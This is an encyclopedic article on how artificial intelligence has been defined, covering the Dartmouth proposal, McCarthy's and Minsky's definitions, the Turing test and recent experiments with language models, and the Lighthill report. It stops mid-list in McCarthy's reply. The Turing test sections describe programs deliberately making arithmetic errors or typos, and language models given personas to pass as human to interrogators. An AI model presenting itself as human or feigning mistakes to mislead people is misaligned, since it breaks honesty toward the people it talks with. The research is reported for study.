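# Definitions of artificial intelligence: imitating human intelligence or achieving goals

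## Two ways of defining artificial intelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines, nearly always computer programs, to do things that people regard as intelligent. The term also refers to the machines themselves. It has been in use since 1955, but people have never agreed on what it includes. Most definitions are either human-based or goal-based. A system is intelligent under a human-based definition if it thinks, behaves or performs like a person, and under a goal-based definition if it achieves goals or reasons correctly, by whatever method.

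Many programs fit both definitions. A program that translates well from French to English, for example, does what a human translator does and also achieves a goal. The definitions differ on a program that wins at chess by methods no person could use, or one that passes for a person in conversation but does little else. Funding reviews, benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score and compare systems) and statutes all rely on some definition of AI, so the choice of definition affects what researchers study and which systems a law covers.

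### The Dartmouth proposal and Minsky's definition

The name "artificial intelligence" comes from a funding proposal. In August 1955, four researchers asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 to hold a two-month workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire the following summer. They were John McCarthy, an assistant professor of mathematics at Dartmouth, Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) starts from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence, including learning, can in principle be described so exactly that a machine could simulate it. The conjecture does not mention people, but the next sentence of the proposal lists solving "kinds of problems now reserved for humans" among the workshop's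 aims.

Both families of definition already appear in the organisers' individual research plans. Minsky proposed a machine that would learn by trial and error, given a criterion of success and failure. It would gradually build an internal model of its surroundings and try out solutions there before acting, but it did not need to resemble a person. Rochester wanted machines capable of originality and saw two reasonable approaches. Researchers could find out how the brain produces originality and copy it, or they could write programs to solve real problems that require originality. He expected either approach to succeed eventually, and had so far put most of his effort into the first.

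An explicit test by comparison with people came a year later, when McCarthy sent round a list of people interested in the subject after the workshop. In an accompanying note, he wrote that "for the present purpose" the problem was to get a machine to act "in ways that would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". A later typeset copy of the proposal includes this list at the end, and readers have treated the two texts as one. Nilsson (2012), in *John McCarthy*, a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, quotes the conjecture and the test as a single passage from the 1955 proposal. The conjecture is a claim about intelligence that could turn out to be false, whereas the 1956 test is a working definition that McCarthy chose in order to get on with the job, without trying to cover every use of the word.

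The best-known definition of AI by comparison with people comes from Minsky's preface to *Semantic Information Processing*, a 1968 collection of papers. He described AI as a science concerned with "making machines do things that would require intelligence if done by men". The definition refers to people only to determine which tasks count, so a machine can meet it without working the way a person does.

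It is disputed whether Minsky's definition needs to mention humans at all. Rapaport (2020) held that the words "if done by men" can be deleted. He was replying, in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, to Pei Wang, who defines intelligence as a capacity to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. The shortened definition is grammatical, but it refers to things that require intelligence without giving any way to tell which things those are. The deleted words provided a test, though an imperfect one. A person needs some intelligence to multiply two ten-digit numbers on paper, so by Minsky's wording a pocket calculator is a product of AI.

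In his later essay *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, Minsky drew "no boundary" between explaining how people think and designing an intelligent machine, and he saw little use in separating the two.

### McCarthy's definition of 2007

In September 2007, Nils Nilsson interviewed John McCarthy, a fellow AI researcher, for the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007). When Nilsson mentioned using computers to imitate intelligence, McCarthy objected to the word "imitate". He said that intelligence is an ability to do certain things, whether the thing that does them is "human, or a Martian, or a mechanism".

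Two months later, McCarthy (2007) set the view out more fully in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, a question-and-answer article for lay readers. It defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" limits intelligence to the information processing that goes into choosing what to do, and excludes other things that help in achieving goals, such as physical strength and money. McCarthy found varying kinds and degrees of intelligence in people, many animals and some machines. He answered the question of whether AI is about simulating human intelligence with "Sometimes but not always or even usually." Researchers can learn from watching people or from noticing how they solve problems themselves. But most of the work involves studying problems found in the world, and researchers may use methods that have not been observed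 in people or that need far more computing than a person could do.

In 1974, McCarthy already wanted the field to study problem solving "independently of its realization in animals or humans", according to a passage in Rapaport's list *Some Definitions of "Artificial Intelligence"*.

McCarthy acknowledged in the article that his definition was incomplete. When his imagined questioner asked for a solid definition of intelligence that does not depend on relating it to human intelligence, he answered "Not yet". He explained that researchers understood only some of the mechanisms of intelligence and could not say in general which computational procedures should be called intelligent. He therefore refused to treat "Is this machine intelligent?" as a yes-or-no question, and allowed that a program that does well using only well-understood mechanisms is "somewhat intelligent". Although he did not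 model machines on people, he still used human ability as the standard when he described the field's aim, which is to make programs that solve problems and achieve goals as well as humans do.

### The four-cell grid

The most widely used scheme for sorting definitions of artificial intelligence comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. It sorts definitions by whether they measure a system against humans or against an ideal, and by whether they apply that standard to how the system thinks or to how it behaves. Russell and Norvig call a system that meets the ideal "rational", meaning roughly that it does what it can expect to work best, given what it knows. The two distinctions produce four categories, and *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020) gives a published definition for each.

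| | Thinking | Behaving |
|---|---|---|
| **Human** | Deutsche Telekom: the "imitation of human intelligence processes by machines" | The Alan Turing Institute: getting computers to do things that "require intelligence when done by humans" |
| **Ideal** | Google: programming "that learns and adapts" | European Commission: systems that behave intelligently by analysing their environment and acting, with some autonomy, to achieve specific goals |

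The Turing Institute's definition is Minsky's with two or three words changed. McCarthy's definition belongs in the same group as the Commission's, although he puts some emphasis on thinking by specifying the computational part of achieving goals.

The rows call for different kinds of work. Making a program think or act like a person requires finding out how people think and act through observation and experiment, as in psychology. Making a program meet an ideal standard requires mathematics and engineering, because the standard is a specification and one can sometimes prove that a design meets it.

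The columns, thinking and acting, are harder to keep apart. Google's phrase is listed under ideal thinking, but it does not mention correct inference, and a program that acquired ordinary human prejudices by learning and adapting would satisfy it. Patrick Winston's 1992 textbook defined AI as the study of the computations that make it possible to perceive, reason and act, and Russell and Norvig put this under thinking even though it includes acting. A person's definition can also change cells. Nilsson wrote in 1971 that AI aims at machines for "tasks normally requiring human intelligence". By 1998 he was describing its subject as intelligent behaviour in artifacts, without mentioning humans, and Russell and Norvig's textbook places that definition in the ideal row.

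The grid still works as a rough way to sort research. Krafft and colleagues report that Latanya Sweeney applied it to 996 works cited in the textbook and put 987 of them in the ideal row. Russell and Norvig chose the works and prefer the ideal row, which biases the sample toward that result, but a margin this wide is hard to explain by selection alone.

### A thermostat, a chess engine and a chatbot

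A household thermostat measures the temperature of a room and switches the heating on or off to keep the room near a setting. It takes in information about its environment and acts, without supervision, to achieve a specific goal, so it falls under ideal behaviour, but hardly anyone would call it AI. The Commission's definition could exclude it only by requiring that the behaviour be intelligent, and "intelligent" is the word that needs explaining. McCarthy's definition works better here. Almost none of a simple thermostat's success comes from computation, so its degree of intelligence is close to nil. That is an acceptable answer on a scale of degrees, but much less acceptable to anyone who has to draw a line between what is AI and what isn't.

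A chess engine also fits under ideal behaviour, and more easily, because the rules fix the goal and the engine pursues it better than people do. McCarthy noted that beating a world champion by brute force takes a program able to examine some 200 million positions a second. No human player does this, so the engine does not fit the cell for human thinking. The cell for human behaviour is harder to apply, because Krafft and colleagues describe it as covering both definitions that stress "meeting human performance" and those that stress behaving as people do. A chess engine meets and passes human performance, but it does not play like a person, and strong players can often tell.

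A chatbot that poses as a person belongs under human behaviour, almost by definition. Its place in the other cells is uncertain. A transcript of its conversation does not show whether anything like human thought produced it. Whether its behaviour is ideal depends on the goal that someone has set. A chatbot that makes a plausible slip in arithmetic has acted well if the goal is to be taken for human, but has failed if the goal is to give correct answers. The judgement also depends on who is making it. McCarthy, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of restricted trials of this kind, remarked that some people are easily led to believe that "a rather dumb program is intelligent".

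### Human-like and human-level

Intelligence "like a person's" can mean two things. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) distinguishes human-like intelligence, which means thinking by processes comparable to people's, from human-level intelligence, which means thinking as well as people do by any process. A system can have either without the other. A chess engine is at or above human level in its one task but is not human-like. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, by contrast, wanted their General Problem Solver, written around 1960, to be human-like. They were less interested in whether it got the right answers than in whether it took its steps in the same order, and with the same timing, as human subjects given the same problems. A program could meet that standard and still be a poor problem solver.

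Subasioglu and Subasioglu want the field to aim at human-like processes. Their main argument is that a definition based only on performance gives no guidance about what to build. They add that a poor test score does not show whether a system lacks ability or was never trained on the material. McCarthy's article contains a reply to the first argument. Psychologists and their colleagues had not yet worked out exactly what the human abilities are, so it was unclear what to copy, and he thought the best organisation for a machine was very likely different from a human's.

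McCarthy did not judge programs by performance alone. He wrote that when a program needs enormous amounts of computation to do as well as a person, its designers have failed to understand the mechanisms that would do the task efficiently. He complained that competition had taken over computer chess, as if geneticists after 1910 had organised fruit fly races and bred flies to win them. His criticism is a good reason to study how people play chess, but a weak reason to deny that a program that beats them has some of the ability his own definition describes.

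"Human-level" is hard to apply to machines because they do not develop abilities in the same order as humans. In children, the ability to repeat back a long string of digits correlates with other mental abilities, but any computer can do it. McCarthy observed that programs in 2007 had some abilities that children develop only as teenagers and lacked others that two-year-olds have. A claim that a system has reached human level therefore needs to state which tasks it was judged on and which people it was compared with.

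### Methods that stop counting as AI

People tend to stop calling a method AI once it works. In 1971, the British AI researcher Donald Michie reported a suggestion by his colleague Bertram Raphael that AI is just a label for problems people "do not yet know how to solve properly by computer". It follows, as Rapaport notes in his list, that a solved problem is no longer AI. The list also includes a 1994 newsgroup message in which Dick Keene, a software engineer at Sun Microsystems, claimed that menus were once considered an AI technique for understanding natural language, because they showed the user every word the system knew.

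The best-known version of the complaint is "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore". Writers usually credit it to McCarthy, but the attribution is late. Garson's *Quote*, a posting to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, lists dated versions of the saying. It dates this wording to October 2011, the month McCarthy died, when the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer attributed it to him. People were making similar remarks by the mid-1980s. For instance, Roger Schank and Larry Hunter wrote in 1985 that an AI idea stops being AI, in some sense, when someone turns it into a useful system.

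None of the main definitions supports the habit. Chess still requires intelligence when people play it, so a chess engine meets Minsky's definition as well now as it would have in 1968. It also meets McCarthy's, because a program does not get worse at achieving goals when its designers come to understand it. The habit fits only definitions that limit AI to what computers cannot yet do well. Elaine Rich and Kevin Knight's 1991 textbook, for example, defines AI as research into getting computers to do what people currently do better. Under that definition, a task stops counting as AI once people are no longer better at it.

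### What a definition is for

Raphael's remark is a reasonably accurate description of how people talk about artificial intelligence, but it would be useless as a legal definition. Much of the disagreement over definitions eases once people consider what a definition will be used for.

One job of a definition is to record how people use a term, as a dictionary does. Rapaport calls such definitions backward-looking because they rest on what researchers have tried or achieved. An accurate record of usage may be untidy. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and argues that people use the term as if it referred to a coherent set of technologies when it does not. This is an objection to treating usage as a guide to what exists, and it has less force against someone who states a meaning and keeps to it.

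A definition can also guide future research. Rapaport counts the Dartmouth conjecture as one such definition because it gave researchers something to attempt. Definitions of this kind can be vague, and there can be more than one. Rapaport cites Stuart Shapiro's division of AI into three undertakings: extending what programmers can get computers to do by any means available, modelling human thought, and finding out whether thought in general is computable. A program that succeeds at the first may be useless for the second.

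Someone building a test has less freedom, because a test must produce a result. The builder has to define "intelligent" through specific tasks and a scoring method, and decide whether a machine earns credit for answering well or for answering as a person would.

A law needs a definition of AI that officials can apply to a particular product. Krafft and colleagues judge definitions for this purpose by whether they help anyone to carry out the policy, and many do not. One expert committee, AI4People, described AI as a resource that "can hugely enhance human agency", but that description also fits other tools, such as bicycles. Errors matter more in a law than in a textbook, because a legal definition that covers thermostats gives their makers legal duties. If officials instead rely on their own sense of what AI is, they leave out familiar tools. In earlier research on city governments, which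 Krafft and colleagues cite, employees did not consider automated licence plate readers to be AI, nor software that compares booking photographs by facial recognition.

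## Turing's imitation game as a test of intelligence

The best-known test of machine intelligence compares machines with people, and it is older than the name "artificial intelligence". In 1950, the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the imitation game, now usually called the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. Copeland (2004), in *The Essential Turing*, finds a restricted form of the game in the closing paragraphs of Turing's earlier paper "Intelligent Machinery".

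### The rules, and what Turing claimed for them

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with the imitation game. He declined to define "machine" and "think", arguing that if normal use settled the words' meaning, an opinion poll could answer the question, which he considered absurd.

A man, a woman and an interrogator play the game. The interrogator sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and tries to determine which is the man and which is the woman. They communicate by teleprinter so that the interrogator cannot identify them by voice. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. She can do little better than tell the truth, because if she types that she is the woman, the man can type the same thing.

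A machine then takes the man's part. Turing asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often as before. His standard therefore compares two error rates, neither of which has to be 50%. If men fooled the interrogator in 30 games out of 100, a machine would need to do so in about 30.

The paper leaves some doubt about whom the machine should imitate. On a literal reading, the machine pretends to be a woman, and the interrogator does not know that a machine is playing. But Turing later has a man play the other part and assumes that the machine will try to answer as a man naturally would. In the usual modern version, the interrogator knows that one of the two players is a machine and must say which.

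Turing claimed less for the game than many later writers have. He said only that some imaginable computer would do well at it, not that any computer of his day would. He called the original question, whether machines can think, "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and did not define thinking as success in the game. He twice wrote "our test" when answering an objection, so the essay *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley* isn't quite right to say that he was always careful to speak of a game and that commentators turned it into a test.

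Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the correct identification after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026), a study of models that imitate particular people, points out that these numbers are only part of the prediction, though writers have often taken them for the test's pass mark.

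### A wrong answer to a sum

One of Turing's specimen questions asks the player to add 34957 to 70764. The player pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. The player's hundreds digit is too low by 1, which would result from forgetting to carry the 1 from the tens column. People often make this mistake when adding on paper.

Turing did not comment on the error, but later in the paper he considered the objection that an interrogator could unmask a machine by setting it arithmetic problems. He replied that a machine programmed for the game would "deliberately introduce mistakes" chosen to confuse the interrogator.

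A machine that adds perfectly must hide its accuracy to pass Turing's imitation game. To do this, it also needs information about how slowly people add and what sort of mistakes they make. An interrogator can't tell from the transcript whether the machine found the correct sum and altered it or was unable to carry digits, and would give the same credit for either.

Programmers have used this kind of disguise in practice. The Loebner Prize, first held in 1991, was a contest for programs that tried to pass as human in conversation. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), the AI researchers Hayes and Ford described a winning program that sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then backspaced and corrected it at human typing speed. Some judges also mistook a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-composed paragraphs of information.

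### What a pass and a failure show

McCarthy called the Turing test "one-sided". In his view, a machine that passes is certainly intelligent, but a machine could be intelligent without knowing enough about people to imitate them. A chess engine or a theorem prover would fail within a sentence or two, and the interrogator would learn almost nothing about how well it plays chess or proves theorems.

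Passing the test can be much stronger evidence of intelligence than failing is of its absence. Suppose, for illustration, that a machine has a 50% chance of being intelligent, and that 5% of intelligent machines can pass but only 0.1% of unintelligent ones can. A pass raises the probability of intelligence to 98%, while a failure lowers it only to about 49%, since nearly all the intelligent machines fail too. A pass is strong evidence here because unintelligent machines so rarely pass. If they passed as often as intelligent ones, a pass would not be evidence of intelligence, which is presumably why McCarthy specified that the machine must fool a "knowledgeable" observer.

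Turing himself raised the objection that machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called the objection very strong, and replied only that it need not worry anyone if a machine does play the imitation game well.

Turing trusted a pass because the interrogator can ask about almost anything and can follow up on the answers. He compared the game to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it by heart. In his example, an examiner asks the writer of a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The writer answers that it would not scan, so the examiner suggests "a winter's day". This example was a reply to Geoffrey Jefferson, a professor who had said that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt.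 Turing pointed out that we cannot check for such feelings in other people either, but out of politeness we assume that they think.

French (2000), in *Peeking behind the screen*, argued that typed questions can also probe associations that people build up over a lifetime without noticing. French concluded that no computer could pass a rigorous test that included such questions unless it had experienced the world as humans do. If that is right, the test is even more one-sided than McCarthy supposed, because an intelligent machine could fail it for lack of human experience.

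### Imitation and artificial flight

Hayes and Ford objected to making the Turing test the goal of AI research, though they did not deny that a machine able to pass it would be impressive. Some people did hold this goal. Matt Ginsberg, for example, defined AI in a 1993 textbook as the attempt to build a system that can reliably pass the test.

Their main comparison is with flight. For centuries, inventors tried to make a machine that flew like a bird, some of them with flapping wings or a beak on the front. The technology advanced rapidly once builders dropped that aim and set functional goals. The Wright brothers treated power-to-weight ratio, lift and control as separate problems, and solved them with devices that no bird has. Engineers worked out the principle of the airfoil, the wing section that produces lift, from experiments with artificial wings, and only then recognised it in a gull's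 wing. Aeroplanes can now fly at three times the speed of sound, but they cannot land on a branch and would fail a Turing test for flight.

Hayes and Ford thought the test was doing similar damage to AI. To win the game, they wrote, researchers would have to build "an artificial con artist". The test directed attention to what is peculiar to humans, although the general principles of cognition are more likely to lie in what people share with other animals. A machine with a dog's abilities would be a considerable achievement, but it would lose every imitation game. The test also made useful programs look like failures. Critics called expert systems, which apply specialists' rules to a narrow field, "brittle" because they worked only in that field, a complaint few people make about other machines.

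The best defence of the test is that intelligence, unlike flight, has no sign that everyone agrees on. Anyone present could see the Wright brothers' machine leave the ground and stay up, without comparing it to a bird. Even McCarthy, who did not want to copy people, could not offer a definition of intelligence in 2007 that made no reference to them. Until someone can, resemblance to people, the one agreed example, is a reasonable way to recognise intelligence, though it may be a bad way to build it. Hayes and Ford concede something close to this when they say that copying birds made good sense while nobody knew how birds flew. However, this defence gives no reason to build human failings, such as mistakes in arithmetic, into a machine.

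They also had two criticisms of the test as an experiment. A machine passes when interrogators fail to find a difference between it and a human, which can happen because there is no difference or because the interrogators did not look hard enough. The game also registers only complete success, so it cannot measure progress, whereas a battery of psychological tests gives a score for each ability.

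### Jones and Bergen's experiment

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, designed an experiment that partly answers both complaints. Each interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and then chose which was the person. This is harder for the machine than the two-party version, in which the interrogator talks to one partner and can only compare it with an idea of what people are like. *Who are you?* describes a two-party game with over 1.5 million players, in which players who met a bot recognised it 60% of the time.

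The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They played 1,023 games of up to five minutes, with a median of eight messages. The machines were three large language models (GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and Llama 3.1 405B from Meta) and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple written rules. The study included ELIZA to detect careless interrogators, who would choose it as the human half the time if they were guessing.

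All the language models were told to convince the interrogator that they were human, and were given the rules and some recent news. In some games, GPT-4.5 and Llama were also told to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives each machine's win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator chose it over the real person.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
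|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Interrogators did significantly better than chance against ELIZA in both groups, so they were not guessing. They did no better than chance against either model with the persona, and they chose GPT-4.5 significantly more often than the person it was playing against. Both models with the persona passed by the usual standard of 50%. Neither passed reliably without it, but they still fooled interrogators 36% and 38% of the time overall, which was enough to fulfil Turing's prediction of 30%. ELIZA fell seven points short of that prediction.

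### What the persona changes

Persona instructions, which included a few lines about shyness and slang, doubled GPT-4.5's win rate by changing how it wrote, without improving its reasoning. The win rate therefore does not measure intelligence. ELIZA's result supports the same conclusion, since it did about as well as GPT-4o, a far more capable system, and some interrogators judged it to be human because they did not expect an AI to be so rude.

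Jones and Bergen found that interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Interrogators most often explained their verdicts by citing style, such as a typing error. One of the most accurate reasons for judging a player human was that the player did not know something. To pass as human, a modern language model has to appear ignorant of much more than the arithmetic that Turing's invented player had to get wrong.

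Jones and Bergen deny that the models won by tricks alone. They argue that in a three-party game a machine has to seem more human than a real person about half the time, and that slang would not help a program that could not follow the conversation. This is a fair point, and the models' success shows that they could sustain a short conversation on whatever subject the interrogator chose. But the people competing against them had received no coaching, and Jones and Bergen acknowledge that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old.

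One interpretation they offer is that the test measures "humanlikeness", meaning how well a player fits the interrogator's idea of a person. That would explain how a machine can score above 50%, which would make no sense if the score measured how closely it resembled the people in the experiment. Humanlikeness in this sense depends on appearance and does not require human-like processes.

It also matters that these interrogators were lay people rather than the knowledgeable observers McCarthy had in mind, and that they mostly did not ask the kind of question French recommended. Interrogators who said they knew more about language models were no more accurate, but the experiment did not recruit specialists.

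### Longer tests, Finnish and speech

Critics had already objected to the five-minute limit. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues for longer conversations and reports that interrogators picked out ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten tests. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) removed the limit in games with GPT-4-Turbo, another older model.

Jones and Bergen therefore ran the experiment again with 205 new Prolific participants and 15-minute conversations. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5. With the persona, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and Llama 56%, while ELIZA dropped to 17%. Tripling the time helped people recognise ELIZA but not the language models.

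Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran the test in Finland and expected the machine to fail, because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs a good deal from the formal written language. They gave ChatGPT 5.2 the participants' description of the experiment and had it compose its own instructions instead of writing a persona for it. The model passed the test. In 36 games of 30 to 100 minutes, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times.

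ChatGPT 5.2 apparently worked out for itself how to appear human, which weakens one conclusion from the American experiment. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggested that the models could appear human but were less able to work out how to do so.

The Finnish result is less certain than the American ones, however. On Segersven and Henttonen's scale, where 0 is chance and 1 means that every verdict was right, the average was 0.03. With so few games, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.36, so judges could be considerably better than chance without the experiment showing it. The experiment also had no weak program like ELIZA to check that the judges could spot a machine. The games were long, but judges asked a median of only five questions in each. The clearest finding is that when judges relied on language, they were wrong more often than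 right, typically because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author.

Speech is still harder for machines to imitate than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges gave the right verdict on about 84% of spoken dialogues between a person and a machine. Turing kept voices out of the game because he wanted to separate intellectual abilities from physical ones, so a machine doesn't fail his test for sounding unnatural. Other researchers want to test physical abilities too. In the "embodied Turing test", for example, machines must match the skill of living creatures in sensing and moving through the world.

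## The Lighthill report: AI divided between biology and engineering

The question of what AI is came up in Britain in the early 1970s, when the Science Research Council, the main funder of scientific research in universities, was receiving more and more grant applications for work in AI. It asked an outsider, the mathematician Sir James Lighthill, to survey the field. He divided AI research into engineering, the study of the nervous system, and a "bridge" between the two, and he concluded that the bridge was failing.

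### Why the council commissioned the report

*Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey*, which Lighthill finished in July 1972, explains that the council took advice on AI from both the Computing Science Committee, under the Engineering Board, and the Biological Sciences Committee, under the Science Board. The council had specialist reports on AI's contribution to practical aims and on its contribution to neurobiology. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, wanted an independent view of the whole field alongside them.

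According to Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report*, an online archive of the report and the replies to it, Edinburgh was also pressing the council for an expensive American computer, the DEC-10. Most AI researchers in the United States used one. Edinburgh and Sussex were the two main British centres for AI.

Lighthill held the Lucasian chair of applied mathematics at Cambridge and was famous for his work on fluids. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and described the result as a "highly personal view" by a lay person. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020), a historian's study based on Lighthill's papers, found that he charged for 39 days at £12.60 a day. It also found that the council steered him at the outset, so the report was less independent than it appeared. Throughout his career, Lighthill had held that the best research is closely tied to practical problems, so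 he was unlikely to think well of AI research with no application in view.

The council published the report in 1973 with comments by four British scientists. One of them, Donald Michie, who had founded the Edinburgh group, complained that Lighthill had not asked the leading American researchers for their opinions. Lighthill named them in his acknowledgements only because he had read their work.

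### Automation, the nervous system and robots

Lighthill's category A, advanced automation, covers machines that replace people for specific purposes. He included speech recognition, machine translation, factory assembly, theorem proving and the analysis of chemical structures. These machines may use any method, and Lighthill wanted them judged by the same criteria as other automation. That standard was high, since the British authorities were already convinced that an automatic landing system built with conventional control engineering would fail less than once in ten million landings.

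Category C consists of computer models of the central nervous system, which researchers build to compare with experimental data. Some represent a particular area, such as the cerebellar cortex. Others deal with visual memory, the use of language or the order in which children learn abstract concepts. Lighthill avoided the word "brain" because it might lead lay readers to think only of conscious thought and forget how animals coordinate perception and movement. Category C is therefore part of biology and covers other animals as well as people.

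The letter B stands for both "bridge" and "building robots". Lighthill defined a robot as a device that "mimics a certain range of human functions" without replacing people in any useful work. This unusual definition excludes factory robots but includes a program that plays chess or answers questions about toy blocks.

The three categories use different standards of success. A machine in A succeeds if it does its job, which is a goal-based standard. A model in C has to work by the same processes as the nervous system it represents. A robot in B has to do something that people do, but not necessarily in a human-like way or for a practical purpose.

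Michie had drawn a similar picture in a 1964 report for the same council. According to Agar, it showed a dumbbell with automation at one end and computer-based study of the nervous system at the other, joined by a bridge with a question mark on it. The resemblance is so close that Agar thinks Lighthill must have taken his scheme from Michie's, directly or indirectly.

### The argument for separate funding

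Lighthill argued that A and C have clear but different aims. Researchers in A have more in common with control engineers and other computer scientists than with researchers in C, who are closer to neurobiologists and psychologists. Researchers in both categories use terms such as "pattern recognition" and "learning", but he thought this exaggerates the overlap, because getting a machine to recognise a pattern for a practical purpose may be quite unlike finding out how the nervous system does it. If AI consisted only of A and C, the council could fund them separately and universities could put them in different departments.

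The case for a single field called AI therefore depends on B. Lighthill accepted that people were doing a great deal of work in that category, but he questioned its purpose. The justification he considered was that it helped the other two categories. General knowledge about automatic devices might be useful in automation, and a device that mimics a human function might help scientists form a theory of that function. If B did not provide this help, there would be no basis for treating the three categories as one field.

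Most of Lighthill's argument is reasonable, since engineers and biologists do have different aims and a funder has good reason to ask each group what it is trying to achieve. Its weak point is the assumption that B can be justified only by what it contributes to A and C. If research in B has a scientific aim of its own, it could deserve support even if it contributed little to either.

### The evidence against category B

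Much of Lighthill's evidence concerned machines that combined a camera with a mechanical hand. These machines needed a lot of computer time to tell apart everyday objects with very different shapes, even against a fairly plain background. Matching the eye-hand coordination that an octopus can learn was a formidable engineering problem. Many researchers had therefore given up the hardware and were writing programs that solved problems in a simplified world, such as a chessboard or a table with blocks on it.

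These programs worked only when programmers gave them a lot of human knowledge about the problem. Lighthill blamed the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. A program with *n* options at every step has *n*<sup>*r*</sup> possible sequences of *r* steps, so 30 options give 810,000 sequences of four steps and 729 million of six. A program that searches blindly soon runs out of time. Programmers avoided this with heuristics, rules of thumb that usually save searching. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who commented on the report, gave the example of looking for a letter from the council in the file marked with its name. Because people had supplied the heuristics, Lighthill concluded that they had also supplied the intelligence.

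He made the same point about chess. After about 25 years of work, the best programs played like an experienced amateur in an English county club. They chose moves with an evaluation function, a formula that scores a position by adding up weighted features. Human players provided the features and weights, and the computer added speed and reliability.

A recent doctoral thesis by Terry Winograd at MIT had persuaded some researchers that AI was a coherent field. Winograd wrote a program that could hold a typed conversation about blocks on an imaginary table, follow instructions to stack them and ask about ambiguous ones. Lighthill praised the thesis warmly, but added that the program needed a large computer to converse slowly about a very small world, and that the combinatorial explosion would prevent its methods from extending to a much larger one.

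This evidence shows that general-purpose methods had disappointed people, but that was just as true in A and C. Lighthill reported that automation worked only when programs used detailed knowledge of the problem, and that the most general studies in C were also the most disappointing. How he classified results also counted against B, because he treated Winograd's program as a contribution mainly to the psychology of language, which belongs to C. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland, another commentator, warned that without a clear definition of B, Lighthill might be crediting its achievements to C.

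Something similar happened later with expert systems. Jackson objected in *Reply to Lam* (1990) that followers of Lighthill's scheme would place these systems firmly in category A, so their success could not count in favour of B, even though their rules have mixed origins. Research in B could hardly succeed on these terms, because anything that proved useful would be assigned to another category.

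### Basic research, or no field at all

Sutherland proposed that B should stand for "basic" research. He wrote that its aim was to investigate the mechanisms that could produce intelligent behaviour and find the principles behind them, whether or not any animal used them or any industry needed them. He illustrated the difference from C with human short-term memory, which can hold only about seven items. A researcher in C has to reproduce that limit, because a model of human memory without it is wrong, but a researcher in B can ignore it as an accident of how the human brain works.

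Michie wanted to call the same research "intelligence theory". He compared experimental robots to wind tunnels, which engineers use to test ideas about flight. In this analogy, aerodynamics connects the study of birds with the design of aircraft because the theory applies to both, and building wind tunnels is not itself the connection. He admitted that the equivalent theory for AI was still primitive. This was a large concession, since a council could reasonably ask how long it would have to wait for a better one.

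The other two commentators were closer to Lighthill's view. Needham doubted that there were many general principles to find and called "artificial intelligence" a "rather pernicious label" for a mixed set of activities. Christopher Longuet-Higgins was a theoretical chemist who had moved to Edinburgh to study the mind with computers. He agreed that the main scientific value of AI was what it could reveal about human thought, objecting only that Lighthill paid too much attention to the brain's hardware and too little to its software. He suggested the name "cognitive science" for research that expresses theories of human abilities as computer programs.

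The choice of definition affected which body should fund AI. Sutherland did not think the Engineering Board was the right body to fund basic AI. He suggested a panel under the Science Board to fund it alongside formal linguistics and psychological research on thinking and language. Michie defended the field's unity, but he wanted the Engineering Board to support research closer to automation and the Science Board to support research closer to biology.

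### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy made the most complete case for a separate science of AI in 1974. In his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, he argued that Lighthill's scheme had no place for what was, or should be, the field's main scientific activity, the study of information and problem solving apart from their applications and from how they work in animals or humans. He based this study on four ideas.

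1. Anything that pursues goals faces a world with a certain structure. Objects move and are created or destroyed, actions have partly known effects, and some information is available and some isn't. Much of this is the same for animals, people and machines.
2. The process of solving a problem depends more on the kind of problem than on who or what is solving it.
3. Experiments can show which processes and which ways of representing information a given kind of problem requires.
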